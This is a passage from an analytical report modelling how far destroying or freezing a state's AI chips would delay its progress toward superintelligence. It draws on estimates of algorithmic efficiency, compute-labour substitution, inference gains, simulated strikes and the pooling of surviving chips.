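All these results depend on the assumption that experiments limit progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what might happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. If each round of improvement provided more than enough research capacity for the next, progress would keep accelerating with no new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

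Eth and Davidson find that past rates of algorithmic improvement are high enough to make such a loop possible. They discuss two obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and many improvements need experiments that use a lot of compute. They conclude that there may be ways around both.

Five researchers at leading AI companies were more doubtful. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would multiply research labour by 900, but the researchers still expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck.

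Automation speeds research up, but it also makes the pace more sensitive to the loss of chips, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research effort depend on both experiments and labour, giving labour a weight of about 0.67. Suppose a strike destroys 90% of a state's chips but leaves its human researchers unharmed. In this version of the model, with λ = 0.5, research slows to 68% of its former pace, and a tenfold efficiency gain takes about 3.1 years. If the labour comes from AI running on the same chips, it also falls by 90%, so research slows to 32% of its former pace and the same gain again takes 6.6 years.

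### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computation. If labs respond by using 2% more computation per researcher, σ is 2. If they keep the same mix, σ is zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra computation.

The usual formula combines research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single measure of research effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

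effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens when labour rises a thousandfold and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| About 0.7 | nearly 5 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | about 330 times |

The 25-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's scenario, also for a thousandfold increase in researchers, lies between the results for 0.7 and 1.

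When σ is below 1, software progress has a maximum speed that extra labour cannot raise. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, software progress could never exceed about six times its speed at the time. When σ is above 1, enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of experiments, and a software explosion becomes possible if λ is greater than β.

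Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI research. Using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they compared the price of labour relative to compute with the amount of compute per employee. One method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible, but another gave −0.10, effectively zero, which would nearly rule one out.

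The two methods differ in what they count as an experiment. The first counts raw computation. Computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs responded by using much more of it per employee, so computation and researchers look like good substitutes.

The second counts experiments that are nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not substitute researchers for them.

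The data are too weak to settle which is right. Labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computation differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

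How much a strike slows a state's research would also depend on how large its experiments need to be. If a state left with a tenth of its chips shrinks its training runs in proportion, it can run as many experiments near that smaller scale as it used to run near the old one. But it can run only a tenth as many tests of whether a method works at the old scale, and a state refining its existing weights would often want those tests.

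### Whether progress could accelerate without new chips

Even if AI researchers could replace experiments, ideas would still get harder to find. The return to research, λ/β in the equation above, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress on a fixed stock of chips can accelerate if this return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

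Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also take over a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. He estimates this from the growth of time horizons, counting only the 46% that earlier work attributes to software. This condition seems easier to meet, since his central estimate is 3.45 and anything above 1 is enough.

He drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

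The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The 49% figure is therefore too optimistic for a state cut off from new chips, and even more so for one that has lost most of its stock.

Cunningham and colleagues study the same question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. In spring 2026, after scores had risen 16 points since early 2025, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining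 acceleration in the near future.

A strike would still delay a state during a software explosion. If AI did all the research, a state with a tenth of its chips left would have a tenth as many experiments and AI researchers. With λ = 0.5, it would take 3.2 times as long to reach each level of efficiency. If an intact rival needed a year to go from automated research to superintelligence, the damaged state would need more than three. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a delay may be enough is strongest in this case. If progress slows down instead, the damaged state is still behind, but its rival gains less and less from its lead.

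### The time-horizon trend in 2026

Recent data do not fit the proportional rule well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month pace. If the trend continues, models will reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027. Whitfill and colleagues had expected models to reach that horizon in 2029, even if compute growth did not slow.

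OpenAI's horizons and its research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. For the proportional rule to explain the new pace, research compute would therefore have to be growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales that Epoch AI reported. A single lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's for a while, but probably not by that much.

The faster trend does not seem to be a result of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

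One explanation for the faster pace is still based on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, links the pace to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Labs had spent little compute on this kind of training, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

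Alternatively, *s* may not be constant. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that forecasters disagree strongly about whether each gain in effective compute lengthens horizons by more than the last. If it does, horizons could grow quickly during a freeze even if efficiency improved slowly.

The third explanation is that AI itself has begun to speed up research, an effect that the equation of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out. The new METR results give this explanation some support but also show its limits. The models are strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A lab short of chips would have to choose its few experiments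 well, which takes the kind of judgement in which models still lag.

### AI's contribution at one laboratory

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its main estimate, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers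 to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another conclusion, that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

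In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that this rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck view. Progress sped up when growth in labour accelerated but growth in compute did not. If σ were zero, the extra labour would have had no effect.

But a 1.7-fold speed-up is too small to show whether σ is above or below 1. By the formula above, it would take about 2.5 times as much labour if σ were 2.58, and about 3.3 times as much if σ were 0.7. Both figures are compatible with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The two cases become distinguishable only at much higher speeds, as progress approaches the sixfold ceiling. Davidson has always thought it most plausible that compute shortages would begin to matter at such a later stage.

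He also points out that some methods may work only at larger scales. Labs discover these as their training runs grow, and a freeze would stop that growth. Anthropic's acceleration happened while the chip supply was still growing, so it cannot show how much of the gain would remain on a fixed stock.

Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If λ = 0.5, a state that loses 90% of its chips does research at about a third of its former pace. Automation could therefore bring that state roughly back to its pre-strike pace, if its remaining chips could run enough AI researchers. An intact rival with the same technology would progress two to three times as fast as before.

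## Measured gains from better algorithms and how far they replace chips

A state that has lost 90% of its chips needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to do the same work as before. At the fastest published rate of improvement, that would take about seven months, and at the slowest, about 25 years. Much of the disagreement is about how much the gains depend on having large clusters.

### How researchers measure efficiency

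Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it. If a method from 2020 needed 10²² operations to reach some score and a method from 2022 needed 10²¹, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. The same comparison works for inference, using the computation per answer.

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The formula predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of text it was trained on, and lets both count for more in later years. The paper estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

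Estimates published in 2026 vary more widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold for modern models. Tadepalli pooled four measurements and estimated 2.5-fold, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5.

| What Tadepalli pooled | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5 times |
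| Inference prices, with hardware gains removed, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times |
| Changes to language models that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times |

The last row covers the same years and kind of model as the first, but its gain is only 9% a year. That figure comes from an attempt to trace the historical gain to particular inventions.

### Testing the inventions one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They undid its modern improvements one at a time, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and different schedules for adjusting the weights made almost no difference.

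With all the improvements, the model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

Some inventions were hard to test in this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They put mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its weights on each token, at about 2-fold. Better training text added about 3-fold and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Altogether that makes

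7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which is almost 300 times less than the historical estimate of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of several sizes. To reach a modest prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023, and found that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352.

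Another change also helped more at larger scale. Developers have to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured bigger models, but in 2022 researchers found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The remaining inventions multiplied the gain by another 2.6 regardless of scale, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured logarithmically.

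For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade of better algorithms may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better hardware over ten years.

The large-scale figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments whose biggest model had 29 million weights. They also depend on how quickly LSTMs improve with size, which few researchers have studied. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their total is 6.5 times lower than the historical estimate, and their figures stop at 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. In another estimate they cite, the gain from reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though inference then takes more compute.

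### What scale-dependence means for a state with few chips

The small-scale experiments used far less compute than any state would have left. By the same arithmetic as for V4-Pro's training run, 10,000 H100s would complete 1.3 × 10²² operations in about half an hour, and a single eight-chip server would take four weeks. A state that had lost 99% of a million chips would still get nearly the full benefit of Transformers and Chinchilla scaling.

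Its difficulty would be with methods that nobody has found yet. Between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gain in the study rises from 20-fold to 3,360-fold, slightly more than doubling with each tenfold increase in computation. Suppose a future method behaves similarly, and is worth 10-fold to a state with a full-sized cluster but only 5-fold to a state with a tenth as many chips. Both states adopt it. Their effective compute was 10 to 1 before, and is now

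(10 × 10) ÷ (1 × 5) = 20 to 1.

Shared methods leave the ratio between two states unchanged only if the methods work equally well at every scale. If they work better on large clusters, the gap widens even when the states exchange ideas freely.

The weaker state would also find it harder to discover such methods. An invention that greatly improves large models may show only a modest gain in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some would make small models worse. A laboratory with few chips could therefore reject an invention as important as the Transformer after a small trial. It would have more success finding improvements that help equally at every scale, because small experiments can detect them, but these account for little of the historical gain.

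Gundlach and colleagues add that if efficiency gains come mainly from scale-dependent inventions, limits on computing growth, including those from the chip supply chain, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. In a freeze, the undamaged state's clusters would also stop growing, so any such slowdown would affect it too.

### More inference from the same chips

To run more copies of a model it already has, a state must make inference more efficient, and some ways of doing this require no training.

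One gain comes from compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that each step down in precision, down to four bits per weight, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Developers have already taken much of this gain. DeepSeek V4-Pro and the compressed GLM-5.3 both store many of their weights in four bits, and going to one bit would shrink those weights only another fourfold.

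Servers also save work by handling requests in batches, because they can then read the weights from memory once for the whole batch. In the same study, data-centre chips that handled 64 requests at a time produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as chips that handled one. Commercial services already batch requests, so a state could not count on getting this gain again during a freeze.

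Serving software is still improving in other ways. IT-Online reports Nvidia's claim of up to a fivefold gain in four months on its GB200 chips from software alone. This is a seller's best case, for tasks that need quick replies. Software for a new chip probably has more room to improve than software for an old one, and most of the world's computing power is less than a year old. The first year or two of a freeze might therefore bring unusually large software gains.

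A state could also use smaller models for easy questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which a program sent each query to one of four small models on Apple desktop computers or to a large model in a data centre. When the program chose correctly 80% of the time, it cut total computation by 61.8%, so the same amount of computation could answer about 2.6 times as many queries. Misdirected queries went to the large model, so quality did not suffer.

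This also matters after a strike because desktop computers are scattered across homes and offices. The best single model that could run on one answered 71.3% of the study's chat and reasoning queries. Choosing the best of more than 20 such models for each query raised this to 88.7%, though only if someone knew in advance which model would succeed. In architecture and engineering, the figure was about 60%. A state with no large clusters left could still answer many everyday questions, but hard technical work would suffer most.

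The larger and more lasting gains come from new models that match older ones with less computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks these gains by combining benchmark scores with archived price lists to estimate how fast the price of a given score has fallen. Raw prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, according to Epoch AI. But prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits.

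Tadepalli uses open-weight models and a test of graduate-level science questions to isolate the part of the decline in that study due to algorithms, and estimates it at 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). At the central rate, a state that had lost 90% of its inference chips could do as much work as before, at the same quality, after two years. At the ends of the interval, this would take 14 months or more than five years. These recovery times assume that progress continues at its earlier pace and that the state can train the newer models or get them from someone else.

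### Separating hardware gains from software gains

*Intelligence per Watt* also separates the recent gains from better models and better chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran about a million queries on more than 20 small models and eight kinds of chip, and divided the share of correct answers by the power the chip drew. From 2023 to 2025, this ratio rose 5.3-fold for the best combination of model and chip. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

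The split between models and chips changes if improvement is measured per joule of energy instead of per watt of power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that finishes sooner at the same power does better per joule. The improvement per joule was 18-fold, with models contributing a factor of 3.1 and chips a factor of 5.9.

| Measure | Total gain | Gain from chips, which a freeze would end | Gain from models, which could continue |
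|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per watt | 5.3 times | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| Correct answers per joule | 18 times | 5.9 times | 3.1 times |

The energy measure is more relevant to a state short of chips because it accounts for how long each answer occupies the chip. If chips had stopped improving in 2023, users would have seen a 3.1-fold gain instead of an 18-fold one.

The contribution from models is the rise in correct answers from 23.2% to 71.3%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this measure could rise only another 1.4-fold on the same questions. It also doesn't count reductions in the computation needed to reach the same accuracy. The price-based estimate of 3.2-fold a year is therefore more useful for projecting progress during a freeze.

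Newer chips matter even more for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. A chip that generates text has to read weights from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. Newer chips have reduced this delay, which is largely why capacity for agents grew faster than raw computing power.

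The 4.6-fold growth therefore came mostly from buying more and better chips. Multiplying it by the 3.2-fold algorithmic gain gives a rough estimate of how fast the world's capacity for a fixed kind of AI work has been growing. The two estimates cover different periods and kinds of task, so only the general size of the result is meaningful.

| Time | With new chips (4.6 × 3.2 a year) | With a frozen chip supply (3.2 a year) |
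|---|---|---|
| After one year | 15 times | 3.2 times |
| After two years | about 220 times | 10 times |

A freeze would take away most of the growth, but a tenfold gain from algorithms in two years is still large. If that gain held up, a state that lost 90% of its chips could still do as much as it did at the start of the two years. It would be far behind where it had expected to be, and an undamaged rival with the same methods would be doing ten times as much.

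The date a freeze began would matter too. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's own blog, reports that the company's next generation of systems, Vera Rubin, handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 generation. Even if typical gains are much smaller, a state that had installed these systems before supplies stopped would keep an advantage over a rival that could no longer buy them.

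### Measuring progress while computing power was growing

All of these rates come from years in which developers' computing power kept growing. Training compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The historical data therefore do not show how much progress came from researchers finding better ideas over time and how much came from existing ideas becoming more valuable as clusters grew.

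Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The algorithm stays the same and only the clusters grow, so the 63% annual gain would fall to zero if the clusters stopped growing.

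For a state that needs a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the choice between these explanations makes an enormous difference.

| If progress on fixed chips matches | Gain per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| All the small-scale gains in Gundlach and colleagues, including better text | about 1.5 times | 6 |
| Only the gains they found to be independent of scale | 1.09 times | about 25 |

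The slowest rate is probably too pessimistic. It leaves out better training text and everything since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could also enlarge its final training runs once by giving up experiments. Scarcity might push researchers to look for savings they had little reason to seek while budgets were growing. Most of the measurements also predate the speed-up from AI that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026.

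The fastest of the three is probably too optimistic for a long freeze, since it assumes that none of the past gain depended on growing clusters. It is more plausible for the first year or two, because laboratories would still have recent discoveries to apply.

The experiment with the Llama and Qwen models varied computation while methods stayed the same. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to study a laboratory whose computing power stayed level for several years while its staff kept looking for better methods.

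## Simulated strikes: how long destroying chips would delay a rival

No state has ever lost most of its AI chips, so estimates of the resulting delay come from simulations. In a 2026 model of attacks on American and Chinese AI computing, the delay is roughly one to five years. It depends heavily on how quickly the victim can replace its chips, and a freeze would prevent any replacement.

### How the strike model works

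The model calculates the date when a state would train an AI system of a given power, with and without an attack. The delay is the difference between the two dates.

The calculation starts with a target, expressed in effective compute and taken from the AI Futures Project's list of milestones. One milestone is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and another is superintelligence.

The model next forecasts each state's stock of chips. It takes the growth of the world total from a published forecast and divides that total between states using Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI computing power. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

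The third part is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, which is related to the ideas-production equation. A state that loses chips therefore has less computation for training and also improves its methods more slowly.

Finally, the model removes some of the chips and recalculates the date. The simulated strikes differ in how much of the stock the attacker destroys, whether chip production stops too, whether the attacks continue, and whether the victim's government gives the surviving chips to a single project. The results show how much delay follows from a given loss, but not whether an attacker could inflict that loss.

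Two assumptions shorten the estimated delays. The first is that the victim keeps paying for its planned data centres, even though an attack would probably scare off investors and insurers. The second is that better algorithms help equally at every scale, contrary to what Gundlach and colleagues found.

### Why destroying today's chips delays so little

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a state's current chips barely changes the model's timeline, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. The table illustrates this using Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. It gives the state's computing power as a multiple of its level just before the attack, assuming no chips wear out.

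| What the attacker destroys | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 90% of installed chips | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% of chip production | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Both, and then 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 90% of installed chips, during a complete freeze | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A state that loses 90% of its chips but can still buy new ones returns to its old level in about eight months. After two years, it has 86% of what it would have had without the loss. A state that keeps all its chips but loses 90% of new production has only 24% after the same period.

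The strike model shows the same pattern. Early attacks on chip production cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long as the peak delay from attacks on installed chips alone. Once a state has installed most of the chips it needs for superintelligence, cutting off new ones makes little difference. An attacker would therefore have to act before there was much evidence that its rival was close to a powerful system.

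Attacking installed chips and chip production together hardly raises the peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer. A state that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones, so the loss of production continues to hurt it later in the race.

Sustained destruction, in which the attacker destroys 90% of the existing chips and then 90% of the new ones every month, delays a rival longest. The damaged factories produce few chips, and the attacker destroys most of those. Each further loss also does more harm than the last. If λ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, losing half of its experimental compute slows a state's research to 71% of its former pace, and losing 99% slows it to 10%.

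The delay depends strongly on when the strike happens. A comment on *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis of a tenfold loss of research chips, gives figures for one severe case, in which the leading laboratory loses 90% of its present and future chips and the attacker also hits chip production. The commenter is apparently the strike model's author. In this case, superintelligence arrives about 7.5 years late in both the United States and China, but the delay shrinks towards six months as the strike approaches the date when training would have finished.

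The early figure is outside the one-to-five-year range, so that range is best read as a rough guide. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence cause a delay of at most three years in every modeled scenario.

### Pooling the surviving chips

A government whose data centres were under attack could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI company. In the strike model, that company receives 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later ones. It uses all its computing power for research and development, including the 37% that initially served customers. If the government does this in the same month as the combined attack on chips and production, it almost cancels the delay.

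Pooling can make up for so large a loss. Suppose a country has 100 units of chips and its leading laboratory has 25, close to the share that the AI Futures Project's scenario gives the leading American company. After serving customers, the laboratory has about 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips.

| Situation | Units for research at the leading laboratory | Units for everything else |
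|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 16 | 84 |
| After the attack, without pooling | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| After the attack, with pooling | 9 | 1 |

Pooling reduces the laboratory's loss from 90% to a little over 40%. If the attack destroyed only half of the country's chips, pooling would give the laboratory 45 units, nearly three times what it had before. In this example, any attack that destroyed less than about 82% of the chips would, if followed by pooling, leave the laboratory with more computing power for research than it had before. Light attacks can also backfire this way in the strike model. For instance, a blockade of Taiwan could frighten the American government into giving one laboratory more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

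As the last column shows, everyone else in the country, including hospitals, businesses and most of the armed forces, would have about 1% of the AI computing power they had before. Pooling protects the rate of improvement by giving up almost all other AI work.

A state can also pool its chips only once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will centralise its chips in peacetime, in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one laboratory can come close to American ones in training frontier models. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese national project already holds about two thirds of the country's chips. If an attack destroyed 90% of the country's chips and the project received nine tenths of the survivors, it would still lose 87% of its computing power. The United States has more to gain from pooling after an attack because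 its chips are divided among competing companies.

That division is a weakness before an attack. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, but also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If the leading American laboratory had a quarter of the American total and a Chinese project had 90% of the Chinese total, the ratio between them would be only 2.5 to one.

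The strike model probably overestimates how well pooling works. Taking over private data centres within a month would be legally and technically difficult. Chips scattered across many sites are also less useful for one large training run than for inference or small experiments.

### The same strike during a freeze

In a freeze, a state that loses chips to a strike cannot replace them, but it can still pool the remaining chips and improve its software. The closest scenario in the strike model is sustained destruction. By the arithmetic above, sustained destruction leaves a state with 15% of its original computing power after two years, compared with 10% in a complete freeze.

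Even that scenario leaves out the victim's rival. The model compares the victim with its own future had its chips kept increasing. During a freeze, the rival's chips stop increasing too, so the useful comparison is between a damaged state and an undamaged one when neither can buy more chips.

*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* makes almost exactly this comparison for a single company. When the company reaches a given level of capability, its stock of research chips either stops growing or falls to a tenth and stays there. If it falls, the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and training runs in equal proportion, and takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as it would with the stock held constant (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of the company's programming, the central estimate is about five times as long.

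The analysis handles surviving weights more carefully than most models of AI progress. Its main equation is

dE/dt = T × S

*E* is the effective training compute that has gone into the company's best model. *T* is the computation its training chips do each year, and *S* is algorithmic efficiency. Cutting the number of chips lowers *T*, which slows future growth in *E* but does not reduce the *E* already in the weights.

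Simpler models multiply all past training by today's algorithmic efficiency, which gives the wrong answer after a strike. Dividing past training by ten would overstate the damage, because it would imply that the company had lost its weights and had to start again. Leaving past training unchanged would imply that every new method improved the old weights without further training, and a tenfold cut in chips would then slow progress by only about half or less.

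Just after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of its former rate, because the company adds a tenth as much training. The rate then recovers somewhat. Better methods make each year's training worth more, and after a while capability grows about as fast as algorithmic efficiency does. In the notation of the ideas-production equation, the long-run slowdown from a tenfold cut is

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

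The slowdown ranges from 10^λ, the slowdown in research alone, when ideas never get harder to find (β is zero), to nearly the full factor of ten when they get harder very quickly (β is large). With the earlier illustrative values of 0.5 for λ and 0.53 for β, the slowdown is a factor of 4.7, compared with 3.2 for finding new methods alone. The damaged company needs the extra time because it must also use those methods to train a model, with a tenth of the chips.

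A rough estimate from a debate about export controls is similar, though it covers only algorithmic progress. A fivefold cut in computing power would slow that progress by a factor of about two while humans do the research, and by a factor of 3.5 once AI does all of it. Extending the estimate to a tenfold cut raises those factors to 2.7 and six.

The delay in years depends on how far the state still has to go. The table applies the slowdown to three distances, each measured by how long the state would take if its chip supply were frozen but none of its chips had been destroyed.

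| Time an undamaged state needs | Time needed after a tenfold cut | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 3.5 to 8 years |
| 3 months | 18 months | 10.5 months to 2 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3.5 to 8 months |

This also explains why late strikes cause short delays. If a strike slows the victim sixfold with one month of work left, that work takes six months, a delay of only five. But an undamaged rival at the same stage would finish in one month, so even a short delay could leave the victim behind when being ahead matters most.

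In the example above, pooling left the leading laboratory with a little over half of its former research chips. If the slowdown follows the same curve, the laboratory's work would take about 1.5 times as long as before, compared with six times as long without pooling. For a state that has not yet pooled its chips, doing so may help more than several years of improvements in algorithms.

Laboratories sometimes start a new model from scratch, whereas the equation assumes uninterrupted training. Some new abilities may require a fresh start. Starting again takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so a real tenfold cut would probably slow a company somewhat more than the equation implies.

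### How much software progress would continue

The strike model's author argues that destroying chips can never hold back a determined state forever, partly because the surviving chips can still run experiments and no attack can undo algorithmic progress already made. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if both sides carried out such attacks, both would slow down.

There is some evidence that useful research needs few chips. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each had taken to develop. A laboratory limited to eight H100s, or to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could still have developed about half of them.

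That count gives every innovation equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain they measured to just two changes. Half of the innovations could therefore account for much less than half of the progress.

Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed substantial resources, the computation required doubled every year. At that rate, losing nine-tenths of its chips would set a laboratory's research capacity back about three years. In a long freeze, the undamaged side would also run short of computation, because its supply would stay level while the amount needed for the next discovery rose.

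Laboratories may need less of this computation. The AI Futures Project's model, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, treats experiments as the main bottleneck. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sees a good chance that a fixed stock of chips would slow an explosion only in its late stages. If he is right, a state with its chips intact would finish sooner, and a state that had lost chips would be delayed by fewer years, though it would still be slower than its rival.

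### A pause in training at Anthropic

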